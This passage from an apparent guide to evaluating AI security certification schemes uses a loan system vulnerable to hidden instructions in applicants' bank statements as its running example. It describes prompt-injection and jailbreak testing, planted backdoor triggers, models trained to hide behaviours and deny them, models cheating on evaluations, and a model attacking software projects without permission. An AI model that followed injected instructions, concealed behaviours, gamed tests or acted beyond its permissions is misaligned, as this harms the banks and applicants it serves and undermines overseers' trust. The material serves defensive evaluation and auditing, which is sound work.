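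Researchers can also compare companies just above and below a size threshold. Accounting researchers have done this in the United States, where an outside auditor generally has to test a listed company's financial controls only if its publicly traded shares are worth more than $75 million. The audit duty in Illinois starts at $500 million in revenue, but few companies train models large enough for the law to apply, so hardly any will be near the threshold. The AI Act exempts designs already on sale by a certain date, so researchers could compare products released just before and after it. However, providers choose when to release their products, and those that hurry to beat the deadline may be the least prepared.

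The timing of precautions can even reverse a study's result. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues studied 993 Israeli firms that knew of a 2017 government cybersecurity directive. Firms with more precautions had more incidents, probably because many had added precautions after an attack or were attractive targets. The researchers then used only the differences in precautions associated with full implementation of the directive, which firms could have completed well before the incidents in the survey. In this analysis, precautions reduced incidents. For large firms at the highest risk, adopting all six basic precautions cut the estimated chance of an incident in a year from 80% to 42%.

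This assumes that implementing the directive affected incidents only through the precautions. A firm that works through 140 pages of official guidance may also be careful in ways the survey didn't record. A scheme can reduce the timing problem more simply by recording the date of every security change and every incident.

### Random assignment

If 240 companies apply in the first year and the scheme has enough assessors for only 120, it can draw lots to decide which companies go first and which wait a year. Every company still gets its turn, and the lottery prevents the keenest applicants from all being in the first group. Researchers test all 240 products before the draw and again a year later, and count every company in its original group even if it drops out.

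*Information Disclosure and Security Policy Design* describes a larger randomised security trial, which covered 1,262 firms in Asia. The researchers told 631 of the firms how vulnerable they were and how they ranked among their peers, and published the rankings on a website. Spam from those firms' networks fell significantly compared with spam from the other firms' networks. Spam is visible from outside, so the researchers did not have to rely on firms to report incidents. The trial tested publicity rather than certification, but an AI scheme could use the same approach to test whether publishing test results makes companies improve their products.

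Assigning assessors at random answers a narrower question. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues combined random assignment with new payment rules and back-checks, and showed that more honest audits can reduce pollution. In an AI scheme, random assignment would also show how strict each laboratory is, since every laboratory would get a similar mixture of products. If one laboratory fails 10% of its products and another fails 40%, the difference is mostly due to the laboratories.

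### Planted flaws

A planted-flaw test is the quickest way to find out whether assessors notice what they should. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built an online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws and ordered scans from six services that certify shops under PCI DSS, the payment-card standard. A scanner could detect 29 of the flaws from outside, and the industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those. The researchers fixed only what each service told them to and then had the shop scanned again, to find out how little they had to repair to get a certificate.

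The best scanner found 21 of the 29 flaws and the worst found 7. All six scanners certified the shop while it still had serious flaws, such as sending customers' login details without encryption. Some detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but issued the certificate anyway. A study of an AI scheme should therefore record which flaws the assessors find and which they make the company repair.

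Four of the six services were on the industry council's approved list, which requires a scanning service to pass an evaluation on a test site. Assessors may therefore do well in a test they know about and still miss serious flaws in everyday work. Price was a poor guide too, because a service that cost $2,995 a year and one that cost $495 used the same scanning system and got the same results.

Investigators can also test a scheme by submitting fictitious products. For *Energy Star Program* (2010), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, invented four companies and 20 products and applied for a government energy-efficiency label. The programme certified 15 of the products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock, refused two and did not respond about the other three. In two cases the safeguards worked, because a firm chosen by the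 programme had to verify the product. GAO did not test the programme's checks on products already on sale, which might have caught some of the false claims later.

For the loan system, researchers could set up a company and submit several versions of a product to different laboratories:

- One version follows hidden instructions written in Portuguese.
- One has a forgery detector with a planted trigger.
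- One gives the language model access to the payment system.
- One has no known flaw, to show how often laboratories raise false alarms.

The scheme's owner would need to agree to the test in advance, keep it secret from the laboratories and withdraw any certificate immediately. Prompt withdrawal matters because real companies asked to buy products from two of GAO's invented firms after seeing them listed as partners of the programme.

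The researchers must also confirm that each flaw works, because a laboratory that fails to find one that doesn't work has done nothing wrong. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny them when asked. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) later screened 13 of these models under criteria set in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Only 7 passed.

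The way researchers plant a flaw also affects how easy it is to find. An AI auditor with ordinary chat access identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its runs on the AuditBench models, and in 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. A scheme should therefore use several planting methods and report the results for each, because adding easy flaws can raise an average. The AuditBench flaws were behavioural, so these percentages don't show how often laboratories would find security weaknesses.

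### Blind re-tests

Planted flaws show how well assessors work, but not how secure the certified products are. For that, researchers can attack certified and uncertified products without knowing which is which:

1. They choose certified products at random from the register and pair each with an uncertified product of the same type.
2. Someone outside the testing teams removes the names and gives every product a code.
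3. The teams attack the products in random order, with the same hours, budget and attacking model for each.
4. The researchers define failure beforehand and match the codes to the products only after the teams have handed in their results.

The closest precedent is Edelman's study of privacy seals, which used automated tests to compare websites with and without a seal. Rahaman and colleagues also scanned 1,203 real online shops and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. But they had no comparison group of shops outside the payment-card rules, so we can't tell from this figure whether the rules made shops safer. They ran only 17 checks to avoid disrupting the shops. Researchers who test the loan system should attack a copy rather than a bank's live service.

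Companies without a certificate may refuse to take part, especially if they expect to do badly. The uncertified products left in the study would then be better than uncertified products in general, and certification would look less useful than it is. Researchers could buy the products as ordinary customers, but contracts often restrict testing. The contracts for some of the payment-card scanners prohibited customers from publishing test results, so Rahaman and colleagues did not name the scanners.

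Blind testing doesn't remove the selection effect, so researchers should also test products before certification. Suppose the failure rate of certified products drops from 40% to 15% in a year, while the rate for products from companies on the waiting list drops from 40% to 30% because both groups switched to a better language model. The scheme's effect is then about 15 percentage points, not 25.

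### How many organisations a study needs

Researchers usually want 80% power at the 5% level. This means that a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the expected rate without certification and p₂ the expected rate with it. The factor 7.85 reflects the chosen power and significance level. If the yearly incident rate is expected to fall from 10% to 5%, the bracketed term is 0.09 + 0.0475 = 0.1375. Dividing by 0.05² gives 55, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 430.

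| Outcome | Without certification | With certification | Number needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations with an incident in a year | 10% | 5% | 430 |
| Organisations with an incident in a year | 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| Systems that fail a re-test | 30% | 15% | 120 |
| Systems that fail a re-test | 30% | 20% | 290 |

Certification halves the rate in each of the first three rows, but the sample sizes needed differ greatly because rare events provide little information. A scheme that issued 120 certificates a year would have enough certified systems for the third row after one year, but would take about 39 years to certify 4,700 organisations. Re-tests can therefore show whether certified products are more robust years before incident counts can show whether certification prevents attacks. Researchers also carry out the re-test attacks themselves, so they don't have to wait for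 criminals to attack.

Following each organisation for longer reduces the number needed. If the yearly rates stay at 1% and 0.5%, about 940 organisations in each group are enough after five years. But by then the products and the requirements will probably have changed several times.

Many banks may use the same loan system, so one new attack can affect them all. If ten banks share each system and the correlation between their results is 0.1, the study needs about 820 organisations instead of the 430 in the first row.

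A broad definition of an incident lets a study use fewer firms but makes it less informative. In the Israeli survey, 46% of firms had handled an attack in the past year, including attempts that failed, but only about a tenth of those firms reported harm. A study would need about 63 firms in each group to detect a halving of the 46% rate, and about 980 to detect a halving of the rate of harmful incidents, which is about 4.6%. The smaller study could be misleading, because a scheme might halve the number of failed attempts without preventing any harm.

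Re-tests are only a substitute for real attacks, so once enough incidents have happened, researchers should check whether products that failed a re-test had more incidents than those that passed. If they didn't, the re-tests are measuring something that matters little to fraudsters.

### Why reported incidents can rise

A good scheme can increase the number of reported incidents, because companies that look for attacks find more of them. In the Pye Tait survey, 64% of Cyber Essentials users agreed that certification helped them recognise common attacks. Likewise, in the loan system, a bank that never compares the text on the page with the text the model received may count a loan obtained through a hidden instruction as an ordinary bad debt.

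Researchers can correct for this by measuring how often each group detects attacks. With the banks' permission, they submit harmless test documents containing hidden instructions and record how many the staff report. Suppose certified banks report 12 real incidents and detect 80% of the test documents, while the same number of uncertified banks report 8 incidents and detect 40%.

1. The certified banks had about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 incidents.
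2. The uncertified banks had about 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 incidents.

Certified banks reported 50% more incidents but probably had 25% fewer. The correction assumes that real attacks are as easy to notice as the test documents. If real fraudsters hide their instructions better, both groups had more incidents than estimated, and the ratio between them may be wrong.

Banks keep the documents applicants upload, so as a second check researchers can take a random sample of old loan files from both groups and search them all for attacks with the same program. This search doesn't depend on what staff noticed at the time, and researchers can repeat it on the same files as detection improves. The study should also compare bad debts, because losses are harder to overlook than attacks.

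Increased reporting may also explain why identity-theft reports rose by 5% under breach-notification laws that forced companies to disclose low-risk breaches. People who receive a warning may check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed. Kesari concludes from the rise that requiring these disclosures is counterproductive, but we can't tell from the number of reports alone whether there were more thefts or people reported more of them.

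### Collecting a baseline before December 2027

The EU's high-risk duties will apply to the loan system from 2 December 2027, so researchers have just under a year to record what happens without them. They should start soon, because providers will begin changing their products before the deadline. A baseline measured in November 2027 would already include part of the law's effect, so the study would underestimate that effect.

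Researchers need four things from each provider or bank:

- a working copy of the current release, with its configuration
- release and test logs for the past year
- incidents and fraud losses by month, with one definition for all banks
- the result of an independent attack test

The copy is the most valuable of these because it lets a laboratory in 2029 attack the 2027 release and the current one on the same day with the same methods. If 25% of attacks succeed against the old release and 10% against the new one, the product has improved, even if the old release let through only 5% in 2027, when attackers were less skilful. The comparison doesn't show whether the law caused the improvement. The provider may be unable to keep a full copy if the language model's supplier runs the model itself and later withdraws it. In that case, the provider should keep the filter and other components, and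 ask the supplier how long the old model will remain available.

The rules start for all new high-risk systems at once, so few comparable new products in the EU will be free of the duties. Researchers could compare the new systems with older designs that are still exempt and with products sold only outside the EU. Neither comparison is ideal, because the exempt designs will be older and a company that sells everywhere may ship the same improved version to all its customers.

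Banks could agree now on what counts as an incident instead of waiting for the European Commission's voluntary monitoring template, which is due only three months before the rules apply. The data could also help the Commission decide whether to extend outside assessment to more products.

A buyer can ask whether a scheme's owner, a regulator or a research institute has committed to a study. A serious commitment specifies the researchers, the budget, the data they will receive and a publication date. It also lets the researchers publish an unfavourable result without the owner's approval.

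### Results that would count against a scheme

Before the first results arrive, the owner should publish what it would accept as evidence that the scheme isn't working. Otherwise it can explain away almost anything: more incidents as better detection, fewer as success, and no change as a sign that attackers have become more skilful. For the loan scheme, the list might be:

1. Assessors miss more than 30% of the planted flaws that the scheme's requirements cover, or issue a certificate without making the company repair a serious flaw they found.
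2. After a year, certified companies test no larger a share of their releases than companies on the waiting list.
3. The blind re-test rules out the 15-point fall in failures that the scheme promised.
4. Current attacks succeed as often against certified releases as against the copies from before certification.
5. Once the study has reached its planned size, certified banks have no fewer incidents than the others, after correction for detection, or total fraud losses have not fallen compared with those in places without the scheme.

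The thresholds are examples, and an owner could choose others before the study starts. The first result would be enough to suspend a laboratory. The third and fourth would mean the requirements or tests need rewriting.

The third criterion is worded as "rules out" because a study that finds no clear effect may be too small to detect one. Suppose 36 of 120 uncertified products and 33 of 120 certified products fail the re-test. The failure rate is 2.5 percentage points lower for certified products, with a 95% range from a 9-point rise to a 14-point fall. That range rules out the promised 15-point fall, so the scheme fails on that criterion, although it might still have a smaller useful effect.

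If 430 certified banks had two incidents in a year and 430 uncertified banks had four, the scheme's owner could accurately advertise a 50% reduction, even though the difference would not be statistically significant. A bank deciding whether to pay for a certified product would learn almost nothing from this result.

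## Tracking claimed against demonstrated robustness after certification

A study of a whole scheme can take years, but a certifier can start checking individual certificates soon after it issues them. It needs a routine for comparing what providers claim with what independent testers find:

1. Record each claim with its version, configuration, threat model and date.
2. Turn the claim into a number or a yes-or-no statement.
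3. Have an independent team re-test the product.
4. Publish the difference between the claim and the result, with its uncertainty.
5. If the difference is too large, correct the claim, or suspend or withdraw the certificate.

The scheme's owner is best placed to keep this record for all certified products. A bank can keep a shorter one for the products it uses.

### Recording a claim that someone can check

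For the loan system, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Hidden instructions in bank statements change at most 2% of recommendations from refusal to approval |
| Version | Release 3.2, with the exact version of the language model inside it |
| Configuration | System prompt, filter settings, connected tools and data sources |
| Threat model | An applicant who can upload any file and knows how the filter works |
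| Evidence | 6 successes in 400 documents, each submitted once |
| Dates | Day of the test, and day the certificate expires |

The exact version matters because a supplier can change a model without changing its name. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance, but nobody could look for a difference in a record that listed only the product's name.

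The configuration is harder to reconstruct later. ETSI recommends that developers log every change to system prompts and other settings, but doesn't require it, so a bank should make the log a requirement in its contract.

Many claims need rewording before anyone can test them. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports, more usefully, that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. To check this, an outside team would need the same requests, number of attempts at each and safeguards. It would also have to decide what counts as a successful jailbreak, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker.

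### Measuring the gap

Suppose the loan company releases version 3.4, and the certifier extends the certificate after reading the company's description of the changes. An independent team then writes 200 new bank statements with hidden instructions and submits each one once. Eighteen of the statements change the recommendation.

1. The measured attack success rate is 18 ÷ 200, or 9%.
2. The 95% interval is roughly 6% to 14%.
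3. The gap between the claim and the result is 9 − 2 = 7 percentage points, with a range of about 4 to 12.

Bad luck can't explain 18 successes. If the true rate were 2%, the team would expect about four, and the chance of 18 or more would be less than one in a million.

The interval assumes that the attempts are independent. If the team had written ten versions of each of 20 ideas, and results within each group had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would widen to about 3% to 23%. It would still exclude 2%, but the size of the gap would be much less certain.

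Other results would lead to different conclusions:

| Successes in 200 | Measured rate | 95% interval | Conclusion about the 2% claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.9% | Confirmed for these attacks |
| 6 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% | Undecided, so test more documents |
| 18 | 9% | 6% to 14% | Contradicted |

The scheme should publish all three kinds of result. If it published only contradictions, buyers couldn't tell a product that had passed five re-tests from one that nobody had re-tested.

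### Finding the cause

The gap could have three causes: attackers have improved, the system has changed, or the original claim was too optimistic. If the certifier has kept the documents from the first test and a working copy of release 3.2, it can usually tell these causes apart by testing both releases with both sets of documents. The table shows how many successes in 200 documents each cause would typically produce.

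| Cause | Old documents, release 3.2 | Old documents, release 3.4 | New documents, release 3.2 | New documents, release 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger attack | 3 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| Changed system | 3 | 18 | 3 | 18 |
| First result was wrong | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

If the system has changed, the certifier still has to find out who changed it. The company may have replaced the language model, or the bank may have rewritten the system prompt. The team can check by running release 3.4 with the company's standard settings as well as the bank's.

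Another possible explanation for the first row of the table is that the first laboratory measured the success rate correctly but used poor attackers, so nobody had tested the certificate's claim of resistance to a well-informed fraudster. To check this, the certifier can ask the new team to use only the methods and AI models available at the time of the first test. If the team still succeeds 9% of the time, the claim was overstated from the start. If its success rate drops to about 2%, attackers have become stronger since then.

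Causes can also combine. Suppose new documents succeed 5% of the time against release 3.2 and 9% against release 3.4. Better attacks then account for about 3 points of the 7-point gap and the new release for about 4, but these shares are very uncertain with 200 documents in each test. If the old release no longer runs because the supplier has withdrawn its model, the certifier should list the cause as unknown instead of accepting the company's explanation.

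### Events that should trigger a re-test

A fixed timetable misses whatever happens between two dates, so a scheme also needs a list of events that trigger a new test.

| Event | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The company installs a newer language model | All earlier successful attacks before release, then new ones |
| New tool or data source | A bank lets the system read applicants' emails | Hidden instructions that arrive through the new channel |
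| New class of attack | Researchers publish a method that the threat model left out | That method, on every certified product of the same type |
| Incident | A fraudster obtains a loan with a hidden instruction | The same document on a copy of the system, then variations on it |
| Six months without any of these | – | New adaptive attacks with current AI models |

Repeating earlier attacks takes little enough effort to do at every update. OpenAI does this with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. It catches old weaknesses that return but can't reveal new ones.

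A new data source deserves more attention than the work of adding it suggests. An engineer may be able to connect a mailbox in an afternoon without changing the model, but this gives strangers another way to put text in front of the model, which the earlier test result doesn't cover.

ETSI's baseline standard covers only part of this list. It requires developers and operators to review risks whenever someone adds or updates a setting, and it requires operators to tell users before updating a model. But ETSI only recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. A company could argue that its update is part of an existing release and rely on the old results.

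### How quickly attackers' tools improve

The strongest reason for a short interval is that attackers now have AI models that can do much of their work. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that models try to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had compromised a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt.

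GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. If the runs were independent, these results imply a true success rate above about 78% on this network. A real company would be harder to attack, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

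The pace was already increasing before these results. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute tracks the length of the longest tasks that models complete reliably, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. At that rate, the length grows about sixfold between yearly audits and about two and a half times in six months.

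Criminals can't always use the best models, because their developers block many harmful requests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision, are more useful to them. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that these were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyberattacks. *Updates on AISI's work* gives a newer estimate of 4 to 7 months, though the institute warns that this doesn't predict how soon open models will match the most recent jumps in capability. If the gap stays similar, unsupervised models will catch up perhaps half a year after a laboratory tests a product with the best current model, which is a reasonable basis for re-testing every six months.

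These figures are for attacks on computer networks, and attacks that hide instructions in bank statements may develop at a different pace. But hidden instructions also became much more effective against Google's models when a stronger AI attacker wrote them.

### Outside tests that contradicted a provider

In 2025, adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues contradicted the near-zero success rates that most developers had reported. Results for Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, conflicted in a similar way in 2026. A company that Anthropic had hired ran 72 hidden-instruction scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded, but *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported success rates of 60% to 80% in a small sample.

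Both results can be correct. If the 720 runs were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario always had the same outcome, the laboratory in effect tested 72 cases, and the limit would be about 4%. Either way, the limit applies only to scenarios like those 72. A single new scenario can succeed most of the time without noticeably changing the average success rate, but it contradicts any broader claim that new attacks will also fail.

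*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the researcher the behaviour was working as designed. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as a failure, which is a good reason to define success in the record before anyone runs a test.

Other contradictions concern safeguards against dangerous requests. Researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products, tried to get information on biological weapons from major chatbots. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they got past the safety filters within five turns of conversation. No model resisted completely, and the highest attack success rate was 88%.

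The US Government Accountability Office has also tested chatbots covertly. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four chatbots refused at first but later provided information that the investigators considered usable for planning attacks. The tests show that the safeguards can fail, but four are too few to estimate how often.

There was also evidence against OpenAI's claims about Astra's behaviour. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, quotes OpenAI's description of Astra as a model that excels at "respecting task boundaries". The AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, Astra attacked outside software projects without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. If the loan company planned to build on Astra, it would want to know this, even though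 the result has nothing to do with hidden instructions.

### Outside tests that supported a provider

OpenAI's warning about the same model has held up better. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI could not rule this out in early tests of an upcoming Astra model, and it later rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical". The December cyber-range results support that rating.

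An earlier outside test gave a less clear result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two teams used different targets, and "hardened" has no agreed definition. The record therefore needs as much detail for a yes-or-no claim as for a percentage.

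This case supports OpenAI's statement that its model is dangerous. Companies gain more customers by exaggerating a product's security, so OpenAI's accuracy here is only weak evidence that its robustness claims are accurate.

The best evidence for claims of resistance to attack comes from public competitions, where participants' hidden instructions now rarely succeed against the most resistant models. This fits the low success rates that developers report for ordinary attackers, though not necessarily for expert or automated ones. The AI Security Institute also found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight biology models is an effective and selective safeguard, but not necessarily a durable one if someone trains the model further.

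Nobody can calculate from these cases how often providers' claims are true, because successful attacks make the news and researchers rarely write about failed ones. A scheme can avoid this bias by choosing products for re-testing at random and announcing each test before it starts.

### Five sources of evidence after certification

A certifier can rarely afford to re-test everything, so it also needs evidence from other sources, each of which covers a different part of the problem.

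| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance audit | Skipped tests, unrecorded changes, a version that doesn't match the certificate | Weaknesses that only an attack would expose |
| Independent product comparison | Differences between products under the same attacks | Products whose makers refuse to take part, and attacks the sponsors would rather leave out |
| Vulnerability disclosure and bounties | Weaknesses that the provider and the laboratory overlooked | The success rate, because nobody reports failed attempts |
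| Incident reports | Attacks that worked in practice and the harm they did | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported |
| Market surveillance by authorities | Evidence that a company would not hand over voluntarily | Most products, because authorities can investigate only a few |

Product comparisons are the most useful of these to a bank choosing between two loan systems, provided the bank knows who paid for the comparison. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports on a white paper by the testing company NSS Labs about guardrails, the filters and limits around an AI model. The white paper proposes testing how well guardrails detect hostile inputs, stop data leaks and control AI agents. F5, AWS and Microsoft supported the work, and all three sell products or services that such tests could cover.

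Their support doesn't make the method wrong, and these companies know a lot about how guardrails fail. But the white paper offers a framework, so a product that "follows the NSS Labs framework" may not have done well in a test. When results appear, a buyer should ask who chose the products and attacks, and whether a sponsor could block a bad score from being published.

ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. The usual process, in which a company repairs a flaw and then announces it, doesn't always suit AI weaknesses. If the loan company blocks one hidden instruction, a slightly different one may still work. The vulnerability report should describe the whole class of attack, and the company should test other examples of it before treating the weakness as fixed.

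The number of reports a bounty programme receives is a poor measure of security. If a company receives no reports in a year, its product may be secure, or its rewards may be too small to attract anyone. The company can make the figure more informative by also publishing how many people took part and how many hours they spent.

Automated tests need checking as well. The AI Security Institute found that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An AI attacker may reach its goal through a flaw in the test environment that the real product doesn't have, so somebody should reproduce the successful attacks before the scheme reports a gap between claimed and demonstrated robustness.

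### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

Under Article 72 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, and use it to check that they still comply. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an authority can ask for it. The bank can ask for it too, and should check that the provider plans to repeat attack tests as well as watch for complaints.

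Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, meaning those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, and less time for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure.

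A single fraudulent loan of €20,000 would probably not qualify, but the theft of thousands of applicants' financial records might if it breached their right to data protection. Official reports will therefore miss most successful attacks on a loan system, so a bank that wants to hear about them needs a reporting clause in its contract.

The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendments changed who receives some of the reports. Reports usually go to a national market surveillance authority. If the same company or group develops both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the system instead, with some exceptions. The loan company uses another firm's model, so it would report to the national authority. If the model's developer sold its own loan system built on that model, it would report to the AI Office.

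For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to the system and order a company to keep its data. It can make a company's promises legally binding and impose fines if the company breaks them. It must publish its decisions on binding promises and violations, and name the companies involved. Over time, these decisions could become a useful public record of claims that turned out to be false. However, when a national authority asks it to act, the AI Office has up to four months to decide whether to use its powers.

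Products already on sale when the high-risk rules start leave a larger gap. The exemption for unchanged designs applies to the Act's duties in general, including monitoring and incident reporting.

### Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act has faster reporting duties, which have applied since 11 September 2026. They cover software and connected devices, including products that were on sale before the law's other requirements take effect. A manufacturer must report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, or a severe incident that affects the product's security:

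- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident

The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, which helps a bank more than a confidential report would.

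Whether the loan system falls under this law depends on how the company sells it. The law would normally cover software that the bank installs, along with any remote processing it needs to work. It may not cover a service that the bank uses only through a website. If fraudsters used hidden instructions against a covered version, the company would have good reason to treat the weakness as an exploited vulnerability. But a researcher who finds the same weakness in a test hasn't exploited it as an attacker would, so a bad re-test result alone doesn't trigger the 24-hour deadline.

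### Correcting, suspending or withdrawing a certificate

The right response to the 7-point gap depends on its cause.

If attackers have improved, the original claim was true when the company made it. The certifier should replace the 2% in its register with the new figure and date, set a deadline for repairs, such as 30 days, and suspend the certificate if the company misses it.

If release 3.4 introduced the weakness, the certifier should suspend the certificate for that release and leave release 3.2 certified. Banks could then go back to release 3.2, if they are still able to. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state, as the banks would need to do here.

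If the company exaggerated, for example by publishing only its best test run, the certifier should withdraw the certificate. If the laboratory tested with weak attackers, the company may have acted honestly, so suspending the certificate is fairer. The certifier should then re-test other products that the laboratory passed.

In all these cases, banks need a warning before the investigation ends. Until the company repairs the system, banks can have loan officers check every approval against the visible text of the documents. Before lifting a suspension, the certifier should require a new test with new documents, strict enough to show that the true rate is under 2%.

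The AI Act has a similar rule for certificates from notified bodies. If a system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. The loan system will have no such certificate, because its provider does its own assessment. A national authority would have to intervene, and it may not know about the problem unless the bank or the certifier reports it.

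### Publishing results without helping attackers

Companies object that a public list of weaknesses helps criminals choose targets. This is partly true, even if the list contains only percentages. A fraudster who learns that one loan system lets through 9% of hidden instructions and another lets through 2% will look for a bank that uses the first.

A scheme can reduce the danger by publishing the result without the method. The public register would contain the rate, its uncertainty, the affected version and a general label such as "hidden instructions in documents". The company and the testers would keep the documents private. Banks would get the result immediately, and the public would see it after the repair or after 90 days, whichever came first.

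The 90-day limit matters because some weaknesses can't be fully fixed. Without a limit, a company could keep its certificate and keep the weakness secret for years by saying it was still working on a solution. Meanwhile, fraudsters could find the weakness on their own, and banks considering the product wouldn't know they needed extra checks.

### The cost of repeated tests

Re-testing after every small change would be a heavy burden, especially for small companies that update their products weekly. A scheme can keep the cost down by running the stored attacks automatically at every release and hiring experts only twice a year or after a major event.

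Suppose each expert test takes 80 hours at €150 an hour. Two tests a year cost €24,000, or €800 for each of 30 banks that share the bill. For the bank in the earlier example, with 500 dishonest applicants a year and a loss of €20,000 per success, a success rate of 9% instead of 2% would add €700,000 to its yearly losses. These figures are invented, but testing could cost many times more and still be worthwhile.

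Laboratories can also stop a test early when the answer is clear. The AI Security Institute has released optstop, a free tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. In the example, 9 successes in the first 100 documents would have put the 95% interval at about 5% to 16%, well above the claimed 2%. The laboratory has to choose its stopping rule beforehand and account for the repeated checks when it calculates the interval. Otherwise it could stop whenever random variation produced the answer it wanted.

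Some ways of saving money on re-tests make the results worthless. The institute also found that AI agents' measured capability changes when testers raise the limit on computing power. If a laboratory gives its AI attacker a tenth of the budget a fraudster would spend, the product may pass every re-test and still fail in use. A company that can't afford frequent realistic tests would do better to have one realistic test a year and print the date of the latest beside its claim.
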